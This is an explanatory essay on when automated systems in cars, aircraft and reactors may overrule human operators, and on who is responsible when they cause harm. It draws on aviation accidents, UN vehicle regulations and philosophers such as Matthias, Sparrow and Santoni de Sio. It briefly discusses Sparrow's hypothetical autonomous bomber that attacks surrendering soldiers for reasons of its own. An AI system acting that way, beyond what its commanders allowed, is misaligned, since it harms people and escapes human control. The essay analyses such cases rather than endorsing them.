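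The two crashes killed 346 people. Canellas and Haga, who have worked on automation in aviation and military operations, cite them in *Unsafe At Any Level* (2020) as a warning to carmakers. They object to the SAE definition of level 2, which requires the driver to take over the whole driving task "immediately" whenever necessary. They say engineers have known since the 1950s that people cannot monitor a machine well for long. Their article is an argument and reports no new experiment. A trained airline crew with a checklist is also in some ways better placed than a driver. Pilots usually have enough height to give them time to respond, whereas the driver in the motorway example has about a second.

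The FAA relied on software changes, rather than faster pilot reactions, when it let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020. Boeing had made the software compare two sensors, activate only once for each event, and never push the nose down harder than a pilot could counter by pulling on the column.

### Watching the driver and warning sooner

Carmakers and many researchers argue that a driver's usable time can be increased. Camera monitoring that keeps her eyes on the road should help her notice a problem sooner, and an earlier warning lets her start reacting sooner. Some evidence supports both ideas.

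*How Does Approaching a Lead Vehicle and Monitoring Request Affect Drivers' Takeover Performance?*, a simulator study, tested the effect of asking drivers to watch the road before asking them to take over. With this preliminary request, drivers took over in 0.4 to 3.4 seconds, compared with 1.3 to 4.0 seconds without it. The request also reduced the share of participants who took control before looking back at the road, from between 18% and 26% to less than 2.6%. In those cases, neither the car nor the human was watching the road for a moment. This reduction is probably more valuable than the faster takeovers, since a quick takeover by somebody who has not looked can be worse than a slow one.

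The interval between the warnings also matters. *Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems* compared gaps of 3, 5, 7 and 9 seconds and found that drivers took over faster with 5 or 7 than with 3 or 9. The interval made a significant difference only for drivers who scored low on neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and worry. Liang and colleagues describe a similar limit for warnings in general, with outcomes improving as drivers get more time but worsening when the warning comes so early that drivers take it for a false alarm. They propose that cars predict how long a particular driver will need in the current traffic and add a buffer. This is sensible, but the prediction is least certain for the unusual drivers who need the most time.

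A car can warn only about a problem it has detected. Wang and Zhou reviewed 323 takeovers in which the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of them, that vehicle was visible on video but was missing from the recorded signals, appeared in them late, or did not match them. They could not tell whether the sensors, the software or the recording was at fault. If the car's own perception failed, no warning strategy would have helped. Software can also detect an obstacle but fail to recognise the danger until just before a collision. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an Uber test car sounded an alert about a fifth of a second before it hit a pedestrian.

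Earlier warnings are also less useful in emergencies than they seem, because the car could brake by itself instead. A car that detects the broken-down vehicle from 149 metres could warn a driver who needs 2.7 seconds to respond just in time for her to stop. If the car started braking by itself at that point, it could stop with more than 80 metres to spare. Warnings help most when the machine can detect that it is approaching its limits and a human would handle the next stretch of road better, for example at roadworks with confusing lane markings.

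Driver monitoring can fail too. Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, cite interviews with 103 Tesla users, some of whom said the car's check for hands on the wheel was easy to get around or misunderstand. Cameras that watch the driver are harder to fool, but a driver can look straight at a hazard without realising that she has to act.

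In a test-track study, *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a very reliable assistance system for about half an hour. The vehicle ahead then moved aside and uncovered a stationary object in the lane, and the car did not react to it. Twenty-one drivers hit the object although they had their eyes on it, so a monitoring camera would have classed them as attentive until impact. Many had come to expect the car to deal with the object and realised too late that it would not.

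## When the machine is allowed to overrule the human

The drivers in Victor's experiment who hit the obstacle had a working brake pedal and didn't use it in time. If people often fail to use an override, a designer might ask whether to provide one. In some emergencies an override does harm, because a person can use it to cancel the action that would have saved them.

The argument for withholding or weakening the human's veto has three premises: the human is slower than the machine or knows less about the situation, a wrong veto does more harm than a wrong action by the machine, and someone has measured how often the machine is wrong.

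The first premise fails if the machine's information is bad, as it was on the 737 MAX, where software pushed the nose down because of one faulty sensor. The second fails if the machine's mistake is the one that nobody can undo, such as shooting down a friendly aircraft. The third fails if engineers measured the errors in conditions unlike those the machine now operates in, or if a software update has since changed the machine.

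Even when all three hold, the case for a veto depends on whether people can tell the machine's good actions from its bad ones. Suppose that a fraction *p* of the machine's actions are wrong. People with a veto stop a fraction *g* of the wrong actions and a fraction *b* of the right ones. A wrong action that goes ahead does harm *M*, and stopping a right one does harm *V*. The veto reduces harm overall only if

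*p* × *g* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *b* × *V*.

In an invented example, one action in ten is wrong, and stopping a correct action is five times as harmful as allowing a wrong one. If people stop half of the wrong actions and 5% of the correct ones, the veto prevents an average of 0.05 units of harm per action and causes 0.225, where one unit is the harm from allowing a wrong action. The veto then does more than four times as much harm as good. If people stop only 1% of the correct actions, the harm it causes falls to 0.045 and the veto is just worth having. The machine is equally accurate in both cases, so a designer who wants to remove a veto needs evidence about the people as well as the machine.

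### Why pilots must obey the collision alarm

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were converging at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft about once a second. If two aircraft are on course to collide, their systems coordinate opposite manoeuvres and show each crew which way to go, but do not move the controls.

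The controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later their TCAS instructed them to climb, while the system in the 757 instructed its crew to descend. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the instruction to climb, but the captain kept following the controller, who repeated his order. Both aircraft descended and collided about 35 seconds after the TCAS instructions, killing all 71 people on board.

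The controller had less information than TCAS. He was working alone at two workstations, maintenance work had disabled part of his collision warning system, and he told the Tupolev's crew to look for the other aircraft on the wrong side. He also could not see what TCAS had instructed. The crew's decision to follow him was still understandable. German investigators found that the rules on whether to follow the controller or TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory.

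Disobeying TCAS is especially dangerous because the other crew may be obeying it. The 757 was descending on the assumption that the Tupolev would climb. Without TCAS on either aircraft, a late descent by the Tupolev alone might well have been enough to avoid the collision.

In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization made explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if it conflicts with the controller's, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. Controllers must not interfere until the crew reports that the conflict is over. Pilots still fly the aircraft but have lost most of their discretion over whether to comply. The designers still plan for disobedience, and a later version of the software is better at reversing its instruction to one aircraft when the other goes the wrong way.

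The duty to obey also has limits in aviation. TCAS gives no instructions to climb or descend close to the ground, where the manoeuvre could itself be dangerous, so the crew and the controller have to work out how to avoid a collision themselves. When an airliner and an army helicopter collided at low altitude over Washington in January 2025, the airliner's crew had received only an alert that traffic was near.

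### Why reactor operators kept their switches

The operators at Three Mile Island had more time than the Tupolev's crew, but they too overrode a correct machine. They cut back the emergency pumps because they had been trained to avoid filling the cooling system completely with water, which makes the pressure hard to control. The presidential commission on the accident concluded that it would have been a relatively insignificant incident if the operators had left the pumps running in the early stages.

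Locking the switches could have prevented the mistake, but regulators also needed to leave people able to fix problems. The automatic system had not closed the leaking valve, and a person finally stopped the leak by closing a backup valve after more than two hours. The pumps can also do damage if they run when the plant doesn't need them.

Within days, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission told operators of similar reactors to leave the pumps on after an automatic start, normally until they had run for 20 minutes and the coolant was at least 50°F (28°C) below its boiling point. Operators now had to check the temperature before stopping the pumps, and that check would have revealed the problem at Three Mile Island. A conditional veto like this suits a process that takes minutes, but a driver about to hit something would have no time to check the condition.

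The reactor's maker, Babcock & Wilcox, had also had a warning. In 1977 a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had cut back the emergency pumps too. That reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. An engineer at the company wrote that operators needed clearer instructions, but the company had not sent them to its customers before the accident at Three Mile Island.

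### Rescues that a pilot can cancel

Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in a hard turn, when blood drains from the brain, or fly into the ground because they are concentrating on a target. The US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system in 2014. The system continually calculates the path the jet would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up at about five times the force of gravity, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. When waiting any longer would bring the path too close to the ground, the system flies this escape manoeuvre.

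The system is designed to act late. Its developers' first priority was to do no harm, their second was to stay out of the pilot's way, and their third was to prevent collisions. By the time the system takes over, a pilot who was aware of the danger would almost certainly have pulled up. Pilots who are flying low deliberately therefore seldom notice the system, and a pilot's failure to pull up by then is good evidence that something is wrong with the pilot.

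Symbols on the pilot's display warn that a recovery is close. A pilot can cancel the recovery by pressing a switch on the control stick, or pull up harder than the system does. A disoriented pilot could use the same switch to cancel a manoeuvre that would have saved the aircraft. The developers accepted this risk, presumably because a combat pilot sometimes knows things that are not on a terrain map. An unconscious pilot cannot press the switch, so the veto does not interfere with the system when it is most needed.

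By the early 2020s the air force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, had credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. In 2016 it pulled up the F-16 of a student who had passed out over Arizona while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Such counts are more convincing than most claims about lives saved, because the system starts a recovery only when a crash is seconds away. But they don't show how often it pulled up unnecessarily.

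Garmin's Autoland can choose an airport, fly there, send controllers automated radio messages, land and stop. A passenger can start it with a button, and it can also start itself. A pilot can cancel it by disconnecting the autopilot.

On 20 December 2025 a King Air, a twin-engine turboprop, lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers aboard. Autoland switched itself on and landed the aircraft at an airport near Denver, in what Garmin called the system's first complete use in an emergency. Autoland broadcast an automated radio message that the pilot was incapacitated, and some early news reports repeated this. But the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said both pilots had put on oxygen masks, were conscious, and chose to leave the system on because of icing, cloud, mountains and the unexplained loss of pressure.

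The landing would have been the same whether the crew was unconscious or had decided not to interfere. The operator's account that the crew chose not to interfere is plausible, since oxygen masks are meant to keep pilots conscious, but the operator has an interest in how its crew behaved. A cockpit voice recording would be better evidence than the flight path.

If the account is true, the pilots had a usable veto and decided not to use it, which makes them answerable for leaving Autoland on. The operator also complained that the system was all or nothing. A crew that trusted the automatic flying but wanted a different airport would have had to take over the whole flight in ice and cloud. That makes the veto difficult to use, so declining to use it does not mean that a pilot approved of every choice the machine made.

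### Emergency braking and the meaning of a stamped pedal

Automatic emergency braking is the machine-initiated action most drivers are likely to encounter. Sensors detect an obstacle, the car warns the driver, and it brakes if she does nothing. American crash data suggest that warning and braking together prevent about half of the rear-end crashes in which the equipped car would have hit the one ahead.

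UN Regulation 152, which covers these systems in cars, lets a driver interrupt the braking by any positive action that shows she is aware of the emergency, such as pressing the accelerator to the floor or using the indicator. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafters agreed to let drivers switch the system off beforehand because misaligned sensors could make it dangerous, but they required this to take more than one action. The system must also come back on when the driver next starts the car. Australia's expert told the drafters that 93% of people in a survey had never switched theirs off.

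Pressing the accelerator hard does not always show awareness, because some drivers, many of them elderly, do it when they mean to brake. A newer UN regulation on pedal errors therefore treats the same movement in the opposite way. If a stationary car has an obstacle directly ahead and the driver suddenly floors the accelerator, the car must limit the power. A driver at speed may need to accelerate out of danger, but almost nobody means to accelerate hard into a wall a metre away. Both rules rely on sensible guesses about what the driver meant, and those guesses will sometimes be wrong.

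False activations are the main argument for letting the human override the machine. Because real emergencies are rare, most activations can be mistakes even when the error rate sounds low. Suppose a car brakes unnecessarily once every 100,000 km and meets a real emergency once every 500,000 km. Over 500,000 km, it brakes five times unnecessarily and once in a real emergency. The system may still be worth having, since most false activations only startle the driver and the real one may save a life. But a sudden stop on a motorway with a lorry close behind can kill, and a driver who sees a clear road ahead then has better information than the car's system.

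Automatic braking systems do sometimes brake with nothing in the way. In 2022 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints of such braking. Complaints can't give an error rate, because many drivers never complain and some misjudge what the car was reacting to.

NHTSA issued a rule in 2024 that would require emergency braking in new cars and light trucks from September 2029, and estimated that it would save at least 360 lives a year. Cars would have to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph (100 km/h). The rule generally forbids a control whose only purpose is to switch the system off, with an exception for police vehicles. It includes two tests for false activations, in which the car must drive over a steel plate and between two parked cars without braking hard. These tests detect crude faults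 but give little indication of how often a car will brake unnecessarily over years of ordinary traffic. The carmakers' main American trade association challenged the rule in court in January 2025, arguing that parts of it were not practicable.

### What the 2026 UN rules do to the human's controls

A car with emergency braking leaves almost all of the driving to its driver, whereas the UN rules on automated driving systems cover cars that do all of the driving themselves. The UN's vehicle-rules forum approved these rules on 24 June 2026, adopting the same requirements under two treaties. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) explain in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* that UN Regulation 185 binds the countries that apply it, while Global Technical Regulation 26 is a template that countries such as the United States, Canada and China must first write into their own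 law.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of it on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months. That seems unlikely, since CTV News reported that the vote under that treaty was unanimous.

The rules distinguish between systems that need a "fallback user", a person who must resume control on request, and systems that do not. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a system that needs a fallback user must verify that the person is ready before it hands over control. The draft required checks that the user was "awake" and "correctly seated". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the trade association that sued over the braking rule, supported the principle but wanted both words defined. Proposed guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs also covers where the user should be looking,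 and counts the mirrors, side windows, windscreen and instrument display as relevant areas. Looking at the instruments might therefore count as paying attention for a person about to take over from an automated system, although it does not for a driver supervising a level 2 car.

These checks let the machine influence when the human may drive. That is reasonable for a planned handover, because a sleeping person nominally in control is more dangerous than a car that keeps driving or stops. If nobody takes over, the car must reach what the rules call a mitigated risk condition. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes this as a full stop with the parking brake on, which could be in the lane, on the shoulder, off the motorway or in the nearest parking space. The guidance is still a draft, and the forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal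 for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

It is less clear when a car may ignore a person who grabs the wheel. Inside Global Tech (2026), a law firm's blog, summarized the draft and gave "disabling manual controls" while the system is driving as an example in a sentence about guarding against misuse. Disabling the controls could be the safeguard, which keeps a passenger who knocks the wheel from swerving the car, or the misuse, if somebody tampers with the controls to keep others from intervening. The safeguard reading fits the drafting history better. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025) lists a Chinese proposal to amend a provision on the "suppression of controls", which suggests that the drafters were considering when a car may suppress them.

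UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, provides a precedent. The driver can normally override the system by steering or braking, but the car may reduce or suppress the effect of the driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. Suppression protects both cars if a driver wakes with a start and steers towards the car beside him, but it could kill a child if he is swerving to avoid one the sensors have missed. The car cannot distinguish these cases from the steering alone, and in the second its information about the road is wrong. A designer who relies on this permission should therefore have strong evidence that the sensors are reliable in the direction the driver is steering away from, as well as the direction he is steering towards.

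According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafters list the deactivation of automated driving systems among the provisions that still need amendment or improvement.

### Cars with no wheel to grab

In a car built without a steering wheel or pedals, nobody on board can correct a manoeuvre. Along with the new rules, the forum amended about 90 older regulations to cover such vehicles. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* describes the amendments as clarifications, which is largely fair, since most of the older rules assumed that somebody would be at the controls.

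Some people outside the car can still intervene. The system must be able to detect and respond to instructions from police officers and other road-safety agents. Under the proposed guidance, the manufacturer may meet this requirement by using remote staff or by letting the officer drive. Sandhu and colleagues report that vehicles must also support remote termination, and must then stay inactive until somebody restores authorisation. This is a powerful veto over further automated driving, but it cannot stop a single bad lane change. The drafters left remote assistance, such as Waymo's agents provide, for later work.

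Without a human veto, the case for these cars depends heavily on their error rate. The general standard is that a system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected that nobody has defined how to measure such a driver, and quoted NHTSA's admission that the data and methods for such performance standards "do not yet exist". The objection is right, although the association had an interest in looser rules and its proposed alternative, "the absence of unreasonable risk", is no easier to measure.

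The rules deal with this uncertainty mainly by requiring the manufacturer to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough, backed by simulation, track tests and driving on public roads. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This approach suits a machine that will meet more situations than anyone could test, but it means the error rate at approval is an estimate.

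Two other features of the framework make the estimate more useful. Sandhu and colleagues report that it assumes a car's software will not change its driving behaviour by learning on the road, so last month's record still applies to this month's car unless the manufacturer has updated the software. Manufacturers must also report critical events promptly and submit safety data every year. Regulators should therefore learn the real error rate eventually, although other road users will have borne the risk in the meantime.

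### Who should answer when a designer has removed the veto

According to Collision Repair Mag's *U.S. ADS Oversight*, William Wallace of the American consumer group Consumer Reports argued that a system performing the whole driving task "is therefore acting as the driver" and that regulators should evaluate it as one. Evaluating it this way is a good way to set the standard of driving, but it doesn't settle who should answer for a crash.

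There is even less reason to hold the passenger in a car without controls answerable than the driver behind the lorry. The argument for holding that driver answerable was that she had agreed to supervise and could have stopped the manoeuvre. The passenger never agreed to supervise, and the designer gave him no way to stop the manoeuvre. He answers for what he did himself, such as blocking a sensor or ignoring a warning not to travel.

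The designer, by contrast, decided in advance that a person on the spot could not stop the car, even when that person was right. Some such cases are certain to occur if the company sells enough cars. The company should therefore answer for its reasons: whether people were slower or worse informed in those conditions, whether wrong vetoes did more harm, and whether it knew the error rate well enough to say so. "Company" here has to mean the managers who approved the design as well as the engineers who drew it, since an engineer may have argued for a brake pedal and been overruled.

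The company is not necessarily to blame for every crash. If it had good evidence that removing the controls would save many more people than it harmed, and it told regulators and customers about the remaining errors, it may have done nothing wrong when one of those errors causes a crash. It may still be fair to make the company pay, as some legislatures have decided, because it chose a risk that fell partly on strangers and it profits from the cars.

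Regulators share in the decision when they approve a car without controls. Outside experts may share in it too, although the Alliance for Automotive Innovation pointed out that the draft did not say clearly who is responsible if an independent reviewer approves a safety case and a problem then emerges. A reviewer who missed a flaw that any competent reviewer would have caught is at fault, but that does not excuse the company that submitted the safety case.

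The company's position becomes much harder to defend after the first failure. Under guidance proposed by SAE and listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a manufacturer whose system helps cause a collision during approval testing must find the root cause and show that it has dealt with it. Once the cars are on sale, the manufacturer will keep receiving similar information through its reporting duties. Babcock & Wilcox had an engineer's warning about the Davis-Besse incident for more than a year before Three Mile Island, but its customers' operators could at least have left the pumps alone. Passengers in a car without controls cannot make up for a warning that the manufacturer ignored.

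## Whether harm can occur for which nobody is morally responsible

Responsibility is easy to assign when a manufacturer ignores a warning, because somebody knew about the danger and did nothing. Suppose instead that the engineers tested their lane-changing system well, found nothing wrong and told drivers truthfully what it could do. The car behind the lorry still miscalculates the motorcycle's speed and pulls out. The driver is watching the mirror, but she has only half a second to react, and the motorcyclist loses a leg. Perhaps nobody is to blame for his injury.

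People accept that nobody is morally responsible when a storm brings a branch down on a rider. That is harder to accept here because the car pulled out when it could have stayed in its lane, and the rider would probably have blamed a human driver for doing the same. Philosophers disagree about whether such responsibility gaps exist and whether they matter if they do.

### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, wrote about machines that learn, and Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, wrote about weapons that choose their own targets. Their arguments share a structure:

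1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she had enough control over what caused it and knew, or should have known, the relevant facts.
2. The user of an autonomous machine lacks this control or knowledge for some of its actions.
3. The people who made the machine lack it for the same actions.
4. Nobody can fittingly blame the machine.
5. Nobody else had more control or knowledge than the user and the makers.
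6. Therefore, some harms leave nobody who deserves blame.

Matthias begins with how people divide responsibility for ordinary tools. If someone uses a candle properly and burns her house down, she is responsible, because everybody knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. A complicated machine needs a manual to tell the operator what it will do and so give her control over it. But nobody can write such a manual for a machine that changes its own behaviour after the sale.

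One of Matthias's examples is a Mars rover that chooses its route using stored images of the ground it has crossed and a record of how difficult each stretch was. If the rover falls into a hole, the operator on Earth did not steer it there, and the programmer can say that the method was sound and that the rover acted partly on experience it gathered after landing. Another example is a lift system that learns an office tower's traffic and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer might be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the best possible, but could not have predicted this particular wait.

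The lift example also shows a weakness in the premise about the makers. They can predict that some passenger will wait, though not which one. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they guarantee nothing about a single ride, but blame seldom depends on a guarantee. A man who drops bricks from a bridge onto a busy road is to blame even though he doesn't know which car he will hit. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, allowing that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without advertising their dangers.

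Makers also keep more control than the premise implies. Matthias describes a program that looks for lung cancer in tissue samples, which its designers made to err towards false alarms rather than missed tumours. They could not foresee which healthy patient would get a frightening diagnosis, but they decided which kind of mistake would be more common. A carmaker makes a similar decision when it sets how much space the car needs before pulling out.

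Learning after the sale matters less for cars than Matthias expected, because the 2026 UN rules for automated driving assume that cars will not learn after they are sold. Matthias also doubted the makers' control because nobody can read what a neural network has learned, and that reason applies to any car that relies on one. Researchers can now read some of what a network has learned, but not enough to list in advance every situation that a car will misjudge.

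Sparrow imagines an uncrewed aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not mistaken them for fighters, but may have calculated, for example, that guarding them as prisoners would be too great a burden. The programmers are not to blame if they warned the buyers about the weapon's limits, or if the aircraft had learned so much that they could no longer predict its choices. The commander is not to blame because the order to attack did not determine which targets the aircraft chose. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires that somebody can answer for the deaths.

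An army could blame the weapon itself and lock it up or destroy it, but Sparrow argues that this would be punishment only if the weapon suffered in a way that people took seriously. A weapon that could suffer like that would be a moral person, and sending it to war would no longer spare anyone. Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, also think that nobody can sensibly hold today's machines responsible, because anger and praise do not affect the machines. They add, however, that moral practices change.

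Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make decisions their officers do not control but are too young to be fully responsible for them. The comparison supports the view that someone is responsible at least as much as the view that nobody is. Most people would blame an officer who gave rifles to ten-year-olds and sent them into a village, and would not blame him less because a child chose whom to shoot.

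The bomber is also a poor model for the car. Sparrow accepts that a commander is responsible for a weapon that is merely unreliable, much as an artillery officer is responsible for shells that may land off target. He finds a responsibility gap only when the weapon acts for reasons of its own. A car that misjudges a motorcycle's speed is much more like a stray shell than like such a weapon. If there is a gap in the motorcyclist's case, it exists because everyone took reasonable care, and the car's autonomy has little to do with it.

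### When people still want a culprit

The motorcyclist and his family may keep looking for somebody to punish. Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, cites psychological evidence that people who witness a harm look for a guilty party and match the punishment to the wrong and to how much the person was to blame. They tend to do this even if they say punishment is meant to deter. As robots cause more harm, people will look for culprits and often find nobody who deserves punishment, a mismatch Danaher calls a retribution gap.

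A gap in moral responsibility is much harder to close than a gap in compensation. A legislature can make a company pay without proof of fault, or set up an insurance fund, but it cannot make a blameless engineer morally responsible for the harm.

Danaher holds that people deserve punishment only if they acted with intention, recklessness or gross negligence. An engineer who was only a little careless does not meet that standard, so a retribution gap can exist even when somebody is to blame. This makes the gap a more familiar problem than the one Matthias described. Drivers who kill someone through a moment's inattention often get sentences that the victim's family finds far too light.

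Danaher also concedes that somebody who believes strictly in deserved punishment has nothing to complain about, because no guilty person is escaping. The retribution gap is therefore mainly a prediction about how the public will react. The danger is that people will punish a scapegoat, or lose faith in the courts and retaliate themselves. After the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, people in a nearby city threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres. The attacks looked like retaliation, though it is hard to know how many of the attackers had the death in mind.

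Danaher considers holding a company's senior managers responsible for its robots, as officers are held responsible for their troops. Managers who knew this in advance would probably be more careful. But an American military tribunal used this kind of rule to convict the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for atrocities by his soldiers, although his communications had broken down and he said he had not known about them. A rule that strict would make someone answerable for every crash, but some of those people would be innocent.

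### Senior partners and many hands

Other philosophers deny that the humans lack control. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) contrasts two crashes from 2016. When one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in California, Google said it bore "some responsibility". When a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a lorry and the man in the car died, Tesla said the customer was "always in control and responsible". Both companies promised to improve their cars.

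Nyholm agrees that such cars act in a limited sense, since they pursue goals, follow rules and respond to the road. But people start them, supervise them and can stop them, so Nyholm treats the driving as a joint action led by a human. If that is right, the premises about users and makers set the standard of control too high, because a person can be in charge of a subordinate without choosing everything the subordinate does. Nyholm adds that unpredictability alone is no excuse, since someone who knowingly uses a dangerous device that works at random can be responsible for the harm it does.

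Critics have replied that a car can't collaborate with anybody because it lacks the capacities needed to act together. They would treat it as an instrument and hold people responsible for how they use it. This seems a better description of a car, but both sides look for the responsible person among the humans.

Neither description gives the driver control over everything that happens. She is like a driving instructor whose learner swerves too suddenly for anyone to react. Nyholm's account shows that somebody is usually in charge of the car, but showing that this person is to blame for what the car did in a particular half-second requires a further argument.

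It can also be hard to say which human is in charge of an automated car. The driver supervises the car and can switch it off, while the manufacturer understands it better and can update it. Lauwaert and Oimann warn against confusing a responsibility gap with the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contributed to a harm that it is hard to tell how much each is to blame. Their example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, nobody checked them, and the ship had no light to warn the captain that they were open. Several people were at fault, and it was hard to divide the blame between them.

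A crash investigator should be slow to conclude that nobody is to blame. The radar supplier may have known that the radar was poor at judging small vehicles, or a manager may have cut the tests with motorcycles to save a month. In many cases where nobody seems responsible, the investigation is probably unfinished. But some harms would be nobody's fault even if the investigator found every cause. For example, the radar team and the software team might each have left a sensible margin for error, and the two margins might have failed together in a way that nobody had reason to expect.

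### What people owe the motorcyclist if nobody is at fault

The philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He argues that responsibility comes in several kinds and that the ways people hold one another responsible are flexible enough to deal with new machines. Even if nobody deserves resentment for a crash, somebody may still have to explain it or change the design. This is convincing about responsibility in general, but it does not refute Matthias's narrower claim about blame, because an engineer can fully explain a crash without having done anything wrong.

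Peter Königs, another philosopher, argues that those who believe in responsibility gaps have not shown clearly when they occur, and that neither their alleged bad consequences nor the rules of just war give much reason to worry about them. He has a good point in the motorcyclist's case. If the engineers, managers and driver all took proper care, the lack of anyone to blame reflects well on them. The injury is still bad, but finding a culprit would not have prevented it.

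Companies may still use the idea of a responsibility gap as an excuse. An engineer who expects crashes to count as nobody's fault has less reason to run another month of tests. To prevent this, companies should have to show what they tested and why they thought it was enough before anyone concludes that nobody was at fault.

Maximilian Kiener argues that people can make themselves responsible by choice, but rejects an earlier proposal that military commanders accept blame in advance for anything their autonomous weapons do. He objects that blame depends on fault, so a commander who did nothing wrong can't become blameworthy by declaring that she is, any more than she can become hateful by declaring that people should hate her.

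A person can take on answerability, which Kiener understands as an obligation to explain what happened. It can lead to further duties, such as apologising, finding out how the victim is doing and trying to prevent a repeat. Kiener compares taking on answerability to making a promise, which gives another person a new claim on the promiser. That person can hold her to it or release her. People who have suffered harm have a similar interest in somebody owing them an answer, since otherwise their injury is treated as just another insurance case. Only people who took part in making or using the machine can meaningfully take on answerability, and an apology from a stranger might even be insulting.

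Kiener thinks someone can become responsible by taking responsibility, even when nobody is responsible on the facts. This suits the motorcyclist's case well. An engineer from the carmaker could visit him, explain how the software misjudged his speed and tell him what the company has changed, without pretending to be guilty. The weakness is that she might decline, perhaps on a lawyer's advice. Kiener thinks taking responsibility can be a duty when the harm is severe and nobody else can do it, and that employers could make it a condition of some jobs. Before it sells the first car, a carmaker could name the person who will answer for the system.

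Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue that people use "responsibility gap" for four different problems. The table applies their distinctions to the lane change.

| Gap | What is missing | The lane change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Culpability | Somebody who deserves blame | Everyone took proper care |
| Moral accountability | Somebody involved who can explain the action to the people it affected | The driver cannot tell the motorcyclist why her car moved |
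| Public accountability | An official who can explain a decision to the public | The approval authority cannot say why it thought the system safe |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duties and are able and willing to carry them out | The driver does not realise that she must check the mirror each time |

The distinctions are useful because the problems have different remedies. If the car records what its sensors detected and what its software planned, engineers can explain the crash, but the recording doesn't make anyone culpable. Better training for drivers might prevent the crash. Matthias's argument concerns only culpability, so a country could deal with the other three problems and still have some crashes for which nobody deserves blame.

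### Meaningful human control

Campaigners against autonomous weapons made "meaningful human control" a slogan before anyone had defined it well. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) developed it into a theory with two conditions that a system must meet. They adapted an account of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that a person controls an action if it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is her own. A man with severe agoraphobia who can't go outside to help an injured neighbour does not meet the requirement to respond to reasons, because he sees why he should go but cannot.

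Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of humans and to the relevant facts. Good results are not enough to show this, because the system must also be one that would have behaved correctly if the facts had been different. They describe a program that told photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies almost perfectly, but did so by detecting snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

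Suppose the car is following the lorry at 90 km/h and a motorcycle 100 metres back in the left lane, travelling at 150 km/h, will draw level in six seconds. The relevant reason is that saving the driver a minute does not justify endangering the rider, so the car should stay where it is. Now suppose the car's software estimates the speed of approaching vehicles from how the distance between their headlights grows. This works for cars, but a motorcycle with one headlight looks like something distant and slow. The system could pass thousands of tests with cars and still fail the tracking condition, just as the wolf program did. Engineers can look for such faults by repeating a scene with different vehicles, speeds and weather, and checking that the car's behaviour changes when it should.

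The reasons the car responds to need not be the driver's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that an automated car should follow society's traffic rules and perhaps some unwritten conventions, but not one driver's peculiar reading of them. So the lane change is not a failure of control just because the driver didn't request it. It becomes one if she has a good reason to stay behind the lorry, such as a passenger who is about to be sick, and no way to make the car respect that reason.

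Designers can also meet the condition by changing where the system operates. A car that can't deal safely with cyclists could be under meaningful human control on a road with a separate lane for them. A carmaker whose sensors can't judge very fast motorcycles could allow unrequested overtaking only on roads with lower speed limits.

The other condition, "tracing", requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her to account for its effects. The name comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver may be unable to control his car when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his earlier decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to several people, so that a pilot's failure may trace back to an engineer.

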